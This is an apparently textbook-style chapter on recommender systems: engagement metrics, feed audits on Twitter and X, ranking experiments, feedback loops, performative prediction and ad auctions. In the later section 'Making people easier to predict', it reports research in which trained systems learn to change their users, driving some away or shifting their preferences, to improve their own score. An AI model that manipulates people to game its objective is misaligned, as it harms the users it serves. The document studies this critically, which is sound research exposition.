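Ranking by clicks puts A first, ranking by watch time puts B first, and ranking by satisfied viewers puts C first. The move from clicks to watch time does what YouTube said it would, since A drops from first place to last. But it also puts B above C, even though seven in ten of B's viewers didn't find it satisfying.

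With 1,000 showings each, C would get more clicks than B by chance about one time in ten; with 100,000, this would almost never happen. More data makes the rankings in the other two columns more reliable too, but the three rankings remain different.

The site could combine two columns by adding $v$ points for each satisfied viewer to the minutes watched. C then overtakes B if $v$ is above 6, meaning that the owners value a satisfied viewer at more than six minutes of viewing. They can't work out from the viewing records whether a satisfied viewer is worth that much.

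Satisfaction is also much harder to observe. The site records clicks and minutes automatically but has to ask people whether they were satisfied, and most won't answer. If 1% of those who click on C fill in a survey, a million showings produce 30,000 clicks and 300 answers.

### YouTube after watch time

Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*, report complaints from inside and outside the company that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. A spokeswoman told them that YouTube had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, measured by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. People familiar with the plans said that by 2019 YouTube had also introduced a measure called "quality watch time", but had not yet settled how it would work. These internal measures also affected search results, advertising and what uploaders earned.

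Ranking by surveys and likes puts C at the top in the example above, but it wouldn't have satisfied all of YouTube's critics. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out to Bergen and Shaw that people who watch extremist channels tend to like them. The five latest videos on one channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Feedback can also mislead in the other direction, as when many users disliked YouTube's own review of 2018 to protest against the company's policies.

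The organised dislikes are false reports, and YouTube could try to filter them out. The extremist channel's likes are a different problem. They are presumably sincere, so a system that learned to predict them perfectly would be measuring viewer satisfaction correctly. Anyone who objects to the result wants the system to pursue a different goal, one that also takes into account people who never watched the video.

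### What Twitter users said they wanted

The audit by Milli and colleagues is among the more direct tests of whether people want what an engagement ranking gives them. Twitter suited the test because users could switch from the ranked timeline to one that showed the newest tweets from accounts they followed. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. An overlay kept them from reading the tweets early. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked the person about each tweet. They asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, and about the author's emotions and the reader's own. For political tweets, they also asked about the tweet's leaning, its hostility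 and its effect on how the reader felt about each side.

The differences below are in standard deviations. A positive number means that the ranked timeline scored higher than the newest-first one.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
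| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, these results would mean that a political tweet from the ranked timeline was angrier than one from the other timeline about 70 times in 100, and less wanted about 55 times in 100. Across all tweets, the ranked timeline's tweet would be more wanted about 52 times in 100. The algorithm therefore had a large effect on anger and a small one on whether people got what they said they wanted, and that small effect was negative only for political tweets.

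Readers reported feeling happier with the ranked timeline, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that it would increase happiness and reduce the other three feelings, because platforms test their algorithms for whether users come back. They had registered their hypotheses in advance, and all the significant results remained significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested. Using the language model GPT-4 to label the tweets' content gave similar results.

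They then built a third timeline by ranking the same tweets according to the reader's own answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, −1 if not and 0 if the reader was indifferent, and the ten highest scorers made up the timeline. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But most of that improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. People who choose their own political reading may therefore end up with more of what they already agree with. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the timeline became much less hostile without showing readers more of their own side. That tie-break relies on a judgement about what is good for public debate, which the readers had not supplied.

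These results have limits. The third timeline drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search far more and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they answered questions about every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. The audit also captured a single moment, but over time a ranking may influence whom people follow, what they post and perhaps what they like.

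An earlier Twitter experiment, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), compared users of the ranked timeline with a random 1% of accounts that the company had kept on the newest-first timeline since 2016. Between April and August 2020, the ranking gave legislators' tweets a wider reach, and it favoured the main right-wing party over the main left-wing one in six of seven countries. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, which is some evidence against the idea that engagement ranking favours political extremes. This is compatible with the audit, because an algorithm can favour the angriest tweets of mainstream politicians without favouring the politicians with the most extreme positions.

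### Likes and replies

Some kinds of engagement fit people's stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and asked about their personal values, such as caring, tradition and security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each user. They then compared each user's ranking of the values with how common each value was in posts from accounts the user followed, and with how strongly X's feed promoted it.

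The posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values the feed promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own values. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second sample the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts went mainly to posts that matched people's values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, probably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that maximum weight, replies would account for about two thirds of the weighted total if every other action had the weight of a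 like.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that X learns from these arguments and supplies more posts to argue with. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it by changing the weights, and their engagement data come from only 149 people and 961 actions. X may also have stopped using the 2023 weights before they collected the feeds. If they are right, X could reduce the mismatch by lowering the weight on replies, while still ranking purely by engagement.

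### Five other ways to rank

The audit showed people's reactions to individual tweets, but not what would happen if they lived with a different ranking for months. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues tried this with 9,386 Americans around the 2024 presidential election, without the platforms' help. A browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts that Facebook, Reddit or X sent to a participant's computer and passed them to the researchers' server, which sent back an altered list. The experiment ran for six months. A control group of 2,729 people got the platform's own order, with the same short delay, and everyone else got one of five rankers:

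- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that scored well on qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, according to classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political posts with ones that ran against party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
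- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with others that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings.

The table gives each ranker's effect relative to the control group. Polarisation here means the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. The experience index combines questions about meaningful connections, learning something useful, and seeing things that were upsetting or bad for the world, so a negative number means a worse experience. The last three columns show changes in minutes per day.

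| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | −0.14 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | −0.04 | +0.19 |

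Stray and colleagues report that polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankers combined. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how warmly people feel about each party, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. American polarisation has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so they say the rankers reversed about two and a half years of that rise. This comparison makes the result sound more certain than it is, because the 1.5 degrees has a standard error of 0.8, and the data fit anything from roughly no change to a fall of 3 degrees.

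The result for the combined polarisation index is stronger, with a p-value of about 0.02, but it was one of ten main outcomes. If none of the ten had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. All five estimates are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but they share a control group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The fall in the experience index, 0.038 standard deviations, is better established, with a p-value near 0.002. It comes mostly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, both of which added posts to people's feeds from sources they had not chosen to follow.

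In the pooled results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Participants spent only about five and a half minutes a day on Facebook and three on X in the browsers the extension could observe, so the proportional changes are about 7% and 11%. The pooled figures almost exactly match the supplementary results for the two Jigsaw rankers combined, while a simple average of the five rankers' effects on X is only 0.13. The reported increase on X may therefore describe only those two rankers. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

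Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Even Add News, which was mainly meant to improve people's knowledge of the news, had no significant effect on it.

Stray and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, that limited reshared posts, showed less from like-minded sources, removed political advertisements or restored a newest-first feed. None detectably changed polarisation or other political attitudes. By contrast, in an experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down the feed, and after ten days the gap in warmth between the parties had shrunk by 2.1 degrees.

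The results conflict less than they appear to. An experiment can easily miss an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, so a finding of "no detectable effect" may be consistent with a finding of "a very small effect". The interventions also differed. A newest-first feed removes the engagement ranking but still shows whatever a person's contacts post, however hostile, while the browser extensions targeted hostile posts directly or added different ones. None of these experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone. Politicians and publishers might then write different posts, and Stray and colleagues expect larger effects for that reason. They also couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. Both points are reasonable, but neither is evidence of a larger effect.

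### Is engagement a good measure of value?

The best argument for ranking by engagement is that people give up time to engage. Watching a video uses time a viewer could have spent elsewhere, whereas ticking "satisfied" takes almost none. In the 2025 journal version of their audit, Milli and colleagues note that economists usually trust choices over statements, because what people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think a researcher wants. Engagement data is also plentiful, and using it doesn't require a company to decide what its users ought to like. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline, and people in the audit slightly preferred the tweets it showed overall.

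Kristina Lerman, a computer scientist at Indiana University, replies that behaviour is a biased sample of what people want. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), she argues that quick, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more alike from person to person. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore become best at triggering them. She connects this to political polarisation and to teenage anxiety and depression, though she acknowledges that researchers still dispute whether social media causes teenagers' anxiety and depression. Her paper offers a framework and no new experiment. The audit's results for political tweets support her argument, but its results for tweets in general offer little support.

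A simpler objection to clicks is that people click before seeing the video, so a click reflects what they expected from the thumbnail. The viewers of the scandal video chose it freely, and most regretted it. Watch time is better here because people can leave, but it treats a long argument that someone couldn't stop reading the same as a long film they loved.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, at least one ranker increased the time people spent on X by nearly half a minute a day while also reducing polarisation. X's own order therefore wasn't maximising time spent, which counts against the claim, sometimes made by defenders of engagement, that platforms can't afford to rank by anything else, at least for X. The increase is less surprising if X was giving so much weight to replies, since provoking an argument and keeping someone on the site are different aims. On Facebook, four of the five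 rankers reduced the time people spent. A platform that earns money from attention would notice a 7% loss, even if Stray and colleagues are right to call the effects small.

Many platforms use both kinds of signal. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms predict how a user would answer a survey about a post and use the prediction in ranking. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to come back. Milli and colleagues add that such signals still play a minor part next to engagement, partly because there are few survey answers to learn from.

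A new video with 1,000 showings and 30 clicks may have no survey answers, so the site has to estimate satisfaction from people's answers about other videos. More answers would improve that estimate, but if devoted fans fill in most of the forms, the sample will be unrepresentative, as it was in the vaccination surveys.

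## Systems that produce their own training data

Survey answers can be unrepresentative because viewers decide whether to reply. Click records are further skewed because the site's own ranking determines which videos get clicks. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data for its next round of training.

### One turn of the loop

The video site shows the videos with the highest estimated click rates and logs whether viewers click on them. Engineers then retrain the model on this log. The log contains nothing about the videos that weren't shown, so the next model estimates their click rates from old records or from their resemblance to other videos.

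Suppose video A has a true click rate of 10% and a new video, B, has one of 12%. The site tries B on 20 viewers and one of them clicks, which gives an estimate of 5%, so the site shows A from then on. A million showings later, its estimate for A is accurate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point, but its estimate for B is still 5%. A video with a 12% click rate gets at most one click from 20 viewers about 29% of the time, so a result this low is not unusual.

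Most of the errors that persist are underestimates. When early viewers click unusually rarely, the site stops collecting the records that would correct the error. If B's first viewers had clicked unusually often, the site would have shown B widely and the estimate would soon have come down.

Engineers can break this pattern with exploration, which means deliberately showing items that the current model ranks low, to learn about them. If B gets 1% of the site's 100,000 daily showings, it collects about 120 clicks from 1,000 showings, and the estimate of its click rate has a standard error of about one percentage point. After ten days the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, enough to put B clearly ahead of A. If B's true rate had been 5%, the site would have lost about 50 of its 10,000 daily clicks during the test.

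A platform with billions of videos can't test them all like this, so engineers direct exploration to where the model is most uncertain. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) reports a three-month study of this approach on one of the largest short-video platforms. Exploration gave new and little-watched videos more exposure, and the change in the available videos improved users' long-term experience. An ordinary experiment could easily miss this benefit, because once exploration finds a good video, the ranking can offer it to the comparison group too. The study therefore divided the videos as well as the users between the two groups.

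On a site that ranks by clicks, though, exploration will find the next misleading scandal video as readily as the next good tutorial.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the example above, the ranking affected which records the site collected, but each video's click rate stayed the same. Sometimes the prediction changes the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. In their example, a bank estimates that an applicant has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

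Suppose a site forecasts a video's views in thousands and gives videos with high forecasts a better position, so that the average outcome is 10 plus half the forecast. If the first forecast is 0, the video gets 10 on average, and retraining raises the forecast to 10. That forecast produces an average outcome of 15, so the next forecast is 15, and the one after that is 17.5. The forecasts approach 20, where the forecast equals the average outcome.

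Each round halves the remaining distance, so the forecast needs eight rounds to get within 0.1 of 20. More data in each round doesn't speed this up. With a billion records, the first round would still give a forecast of 10, just estimated more precisely. Small samples make the forecasts fluctuate around 20 instead of settling there.

Perdomo and colleagues write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. They then distinguish a stable model from an optimal one:

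$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce. In the forecasting example, 20 is both stable and optimal if the forecast doesn't affect how much the outcomes vary.

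The two can differ when predictions affect how predictable people are. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, given here with invented numbers, a site has two equally large groups of viewers. It predicts a click rate of 50% plus $t$ points for one group and 50% minus $t$ points for the other. The predictions influence viewers slightly, so the true rates are 50% plus and minus $20 + t/5$ points. Retraining repeatedly from $t = 0$ moves $t$ to 20, 24 and 24.8, and it settles at 25.

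| Model | Predicted rates | True rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ($t = 25$) | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal ($t = 33.3$) | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model has a lower loss than the stable model, even though the stable model's probabilities are exactly right and the optimal model's are exaggerated. The exaggeration pushes the groups further apart, and people are easier to predict when their click rates are closer to 0% or 100%. "Optimal" here means best for the objective, so a designer who would rather not change viewers might prefer the stable model, or neither.

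### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For squared loss and a single forecast, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2. In the forecasting example $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so each round at least halves the distance, as it did above.

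If the outcome were 10 plus 1.5 times the forecast, retraining from a forecast of 0 would give 10, 25 and 47.5 and keep climbing. Traffic forecasts can instead reduce the delays they predict, because a forecast of long delays keeps drivers away. If the delay in minutes is 20 minus the forecast, retraining from 0 alternates between 20 and 0 forever, although a forecast of 10 would be stable. Collecting more records per round would not make the forecasts settle in either case.

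The theorem covers a narrower class of systems than most platforms use. Neural networks generally lack the required curvature. The theory also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution of data, regardless of which models were used before it, but a viewer who has spent a year with one ranking may respond differently from a newcomer. When Perdomo and colleagues tested convergence, they used real credit records but simulated how loan applicants would react.

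*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) shows that stable and optimal models lie close together when predictions have only a small effect on the data and the loss has enough curvature. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) emphasises that stable models can otherwise be far from optimal, and develops methods that look for the optimal model directly.

The effects of a stable model can also be missing from the data it produces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a predictor as stable when the data it gives rise to cannot refute its optimality. A bank that charges one group of borrowers high interest may see them default at exactly the predicted rate, and its records would not show that they would have repaid a cheaper loan. To find out, the bank would have to offer some of them a lower rate, which is a form of exploration.

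### The sleep-reminder experiment

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the campaign's effects.

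From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once one of them appeared in their feed. The rest of the ranking, a weighted combination of predicted viewing time, likes, shares and other actions, stayed the same. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of the treated users with 100,000 from the control group, all active on the first day.

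About 18.5% of the treated users received a clip, against 2.3% of the control group. The treated group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. A week-by-week analysis gives slightly different figures for the campaign week and shows how long the effects lasted:

| Week | Use from 1 to 5 a.m. | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
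| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no clear effect |

The late-night effect is clear in every week. The effect on total use is less certain after the campaign, since the estimates for weeks 1 to 6 are only about twice their standard errors. The true effects may be somewhat larger, because the recommender learns from all users and some of the change may have reached the control group.

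Luo and colleagues explain the result as "forced exploration". If the recommender underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it shows them few such videos and gets little evidence that it is wrong. In their model, the platform changes its ranking only when its estimate has changed by more than a threshold, because updates are costly. Suppose the estimate is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the true value is 0.9, and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary viewing records move the estimate to 0.58, so the ranking stays the same. Records from the campaign move it to 0.7, so the platform updates the ranking and keeps the new version after the campaign ends.

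Their main evidence is a lasting change in the treated users' feeds. In the eight weeks after the campaign, these feeds had a 3.9% higher share of games videos than the control group's, a 2.5% higher share of anime, and a 2.4% lower share of videos about books. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment tended to gain most. Time spent on live streams, which this ranking doesn't control, did not change.

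Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations. If the clips had simply persuaded people to stay up, or appealed as a novelty, the effect should have faded soon after the campaign. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, viewers should have become more likely to watch celebrity-related videos in particular when the feed offered them. Instead, they became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear relationship to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that the recommender also became better at choosing videos within each category. They concede that the clips may have made people keener on the platform in general.

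The random assignment gives good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the evidence for the explanation is much weaker. Users in the control group already received about eight celebrity videos a day, so it's hard to see how one more short clip could have taught the recommender much. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6% in the weeks afterwards, less than games, sports or astrology. Under the theory, the change should be largest among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

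Habit could account for more of the result than Luo and colleagues allow. They argue that habit would only repeat people's earlier viewing patterns, but someone who has started watching at 3 a.m. may want more games and fewer books than they did in the evening. The recommender would then have learned from a change in people's behaviour, not from a taste it had missed. Habit still wouldn't explain why a bedtime reminder kept anyone awake to begin with. The platform could have tested the two explanations by freezing the recommender for half of the treated users. If their late-night viewing had still stayed high, habit would be the better explanation.

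The size of the effect is also puzzling. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among users who received a clip because of the campaign. That figure is probably too high, because they divide by the average for all users, including those who never open the app at night, but even a much smaller rise would be surprising for one clip. Among users who had not used the app at night in the previous week, late-night use may have fallen by about 2%, so the reminder perhaps worked slightly for them.

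Whichever explanation is right, the company added the reminder as content and did not change the ranking formula. Watching at 3 a.m. still counted in a video's favour, even though the campaign's stated purpose was to reduce such viewing.

### Making people easier to predict

A system can improve its score by changing its users as well as by learning about them. Suppose half of a site's viewers click on 50% of what they see and the other half click on 5%. A model that predicts each viewer's click rate exactly has an average log loss of 0.446. If the recommendations drive away the viewers who click on 50%, the loss falls to 0.199, although the model has learned nothing new.

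Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define this kind of shift as any change in the distribution of a system's inputs that the system itself causes. The change may affect who uses the service or what each user clicks on. It can be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and the predicted crash doesn't happen. Krueger and colleagues worry about cases in which a system meant to predict users better makes the users more predictable instead.

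Whether a model learns to make its future data easier to predict depends on the training method as well as the objective. In one test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness at the next step. If the second number normally has a variance of 1, predicting just above 0.5 for the first adds about 0.25 to the squared loss now and reduces it by 1 at the next step. Ordinary training almost never produced this behaviour, because each update used only the current loss.

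Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several models in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss was unchanged, but many models now made the bad prediction, because models that had made it earlier scored better when the procedure compared them. A company that runs several rankings for a month and keeps the one with the best results does something similar by hand. Even if each model's loss covers only a single click, this selection could favour versions that change the audience.

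Limiting a system to immediate rewards doesn't always prevent the problem either. In another test, Krueger and colleagues used Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, and gave future rewards no weight. In three of five runs, 80–90% of the system's choices were still for an action that paid off only at the next step. The system tended to repeat its actions, so it credited the current choice with a reward that the previous one had earned.

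The researchers also simulated a news site. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Moving models between separate copies of the environment, so that they couldn't benefit from their own earlier effects, worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

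In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study induced preference shifts, which are changes in what users like. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and they choose more consistently under some preferences than others. A recommender can therefore get more engagement by shifting users towards the preferences that produce more consistent choices.

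Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that maximises engagement over the whole interaction. They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
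|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, changed objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but users ended up with items they would originally have valued at about zero. For the version in the last row, Carroll and colleagues added the other two scores to the objective. They describe the resulting drop in engagement as slight, but engagement was 30% lower than with the ordinary long-term recommender.

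Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real platform, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from simulated choices. A recommender trained with this model did nearly as well as the one in the last row. When the model was used to evaluate other recommenders, its scores were too high. It scored the ordinary long-term recommender at 1.28 by users' original preferences, when the true score was −0.08, but it still ranked the recommenders in the right order.

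### What deployed systems have shown

In both sets of simulations, users changed because the researchers wrote rules that made them change. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift on their news site happens by construction, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The simulations therefore show that a fixed objective can reward changing people, and that some training methods produce systems that do so. They can't show how often this happens on real platforms. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence on preferences in practice.

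Experiments on real services show that recommendations affect behaviour. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) describes one at the retailer Wayfair, which gave 95% of customers its usual recommendations and the other 5% recommendations based on popularity. Customers who got the usual recommendations searched and clicked more and were more likely to buy something. In another experiment, with about 900,000 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries, personalised podcast recommendations led to more varied listening across the service as a whole than recommendations of the most popular podcasts did. A real audience therefore doesn't necessarily become as uniform as the one on the simulated news site.

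*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites a 2014 study in which people received a narrower range of film recommendations over time, though those who followed the recommendations had a positive experience. It also cites work from 2013 on how the ratings shown beside recommended items influence people's preferences when they consume those items.

None of these findings establishes that a deployed recommender has changed people's tastes because the change raised its score. The sleep-reminder experiment measured behaviour for weeks, but the treated users' feeds had changed too, so their tastes may have stayed the same. The Twitter audit compared two timelines at a single moment. A better test would be to randomly assign people to a short-sighted or a long-term recommender for several months and then give everyone the same feed. If the two groups still chose differently, the recommenders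 had changed their tastes, not only what they saw. If the long-term group had also become easier to predict, the objective would be a likely reason for the change.

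## Advertising: click prediction, auctions and who sees an ad

Many video sites fund their recommendations by selling the space around them to advertisers. On these sites, the click model also helps decide whose ad fills each space, so errors in its predictions cost someone money. Even when the predictions are correct, an ad can reach a narrower audience than the advertiser intended, or be credited with sales that would have happened anyway.

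### How a platform picks an ad

Each time a page with a free space loads, the platform runs an auction among the ads aimed at that viewer. The highest bid doesn't always win. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta gives the space to the ad with the highest total value:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality}.$$

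The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this viewer will do what the advertiser is paying for, such as clicking. If an advertiser bids $2 a click and the viewer has a 1% chance of clicking, the first term is 2 cents. A bid of 50 cents with a 4% chance gives the same value. The second term is a score for the ad's content, such as its image and text.

Meta's advertisers generally set a budget and let the platform bid for them. They also choose an objective, which can be to maximise views, clicks or conversions (purchases, sign-ups or job applications). That objective is the proxy the platform's models use to score people.

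### Why the probabilities have to be right

An ad auction needs calibrated click predictions, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, because it multiplies each prediction by a different bid. A site that ranks videos by predicted clicks needs only the right order, so its page would stay the same if its model overestimated every click rate by one percentage point.

Suppose ad X bids $2 a click and has a click rate of 1%, while ad Y bids 50 cents and has a click rate of 5%. Ignoring quality, X is worth 2 cents a view and Y is worth 2.5 cents, so Y should win. If the model overestimates both rates by one percentage point, X comes out at 4 cents and Y at 3 cents, so X wins. If the model doubles both rates instead, Y still wins, but doubling can change the winner when the auction includes a quality score. For example, if quality adds 0.8 cents to X's value and nothing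 to Y's, X should win with 2.8 cents against 2.5. With the doubled rates, X loses with 4.8 cents against 5.

Prices also depend on the predictions. In a common auction design, the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won. Without quality scores, Y pays 40 cents a click, because 5% of 40 cents equals X's 2 cents. If the model predicts a 10% click rate for Y, the price drops to 20 cents. Only 5% of viewers click, so the platform earns an average of 1 cent each time it shows the ad, in a space that was worth 2 cents to X.

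Log loss rewards calibrated probabilities, but the auction tends to select ads whose click rates the model overestimates. Suppose 100 ads have equal bids and a true click rate of 1%, and the platform estimates each rate from 1,000 views. The ad with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate will typically be about 1.9%. With 100,000 views per ad, it will be about 1.08%. The model may therefore look well calibrated across all ads while greatly overestimating the winners' click rates, an error that more data reduces in this example.

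### A job ad that only men see

Suppose an employer wants everyone qualified for a job to hear about it, and bids $2 a click. Men click on the ad 1.2% of the time and women 1.0%, so showing it is worth 2.4 cents for a man and 2.0 cents for a woman. The best rival ads are worth 2.0 cents for men and 2.2 cents for women, perhaps because shops compete harder for female customers. The job ad is therefore shown only to men, even though every prediction is correct and nobody designed the system to favour them.

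Two causes are at work in this example, the difference in click rates and the difference in rivals' bids. Either would be enough by itself, and the price of an audience can even outweigh a difference in click rates that favours women. In each row below, only men see the ad:

| Case | Click rate, men / women | Job ad's value in cents, men / women | Rivals' value in cents, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
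| Both causes | 1.2% / 1.0% | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| Click rates only | 1.2% / 1.0% | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.1 / 2.1 |
| Rivals' bids only | 1.05% / 1.05% | 2.1 / 2.1 | 2.0 / 2.2 |
| Women click more | 1.0% / 1.2% | 2.0 / 2.4 | 1.8 / 2.6 |

With little data, the result would be less consistent. If the platform estimates the two click rates from $n$ views each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.012 \times 0.988}{n} + \frac{0.010 \times 0.990}{n}}.$$

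With 1,000 views per group, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.47 percentage points, more than twice the true gap of 0.2 points, so women will wrongly appear more interested than men about three times in ten. With 100,000 views per group, the standard error falls to 0.047 points, and the estimates are almost never in the wrong order.

To win women's views, the job ad needs an estimated click rate among women above 1.1%, since $2 times 1.1% is 2.2 cents. Chance lifts the estimate that high about three times in ten with 1,000 views, but less than once in a thousand times with 100,000. If 100 employers place ads like this one, about 30 will reach women at first, when the samples are small, and almost certainly none will when the samples are large. More data therefore makes the predictions more accurate, but it also makes the skew in who sees the ads systematic. A cruder model that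 couldn't tell men from women would predict 1.1% for everybody, and the job ad would tie for women's views.

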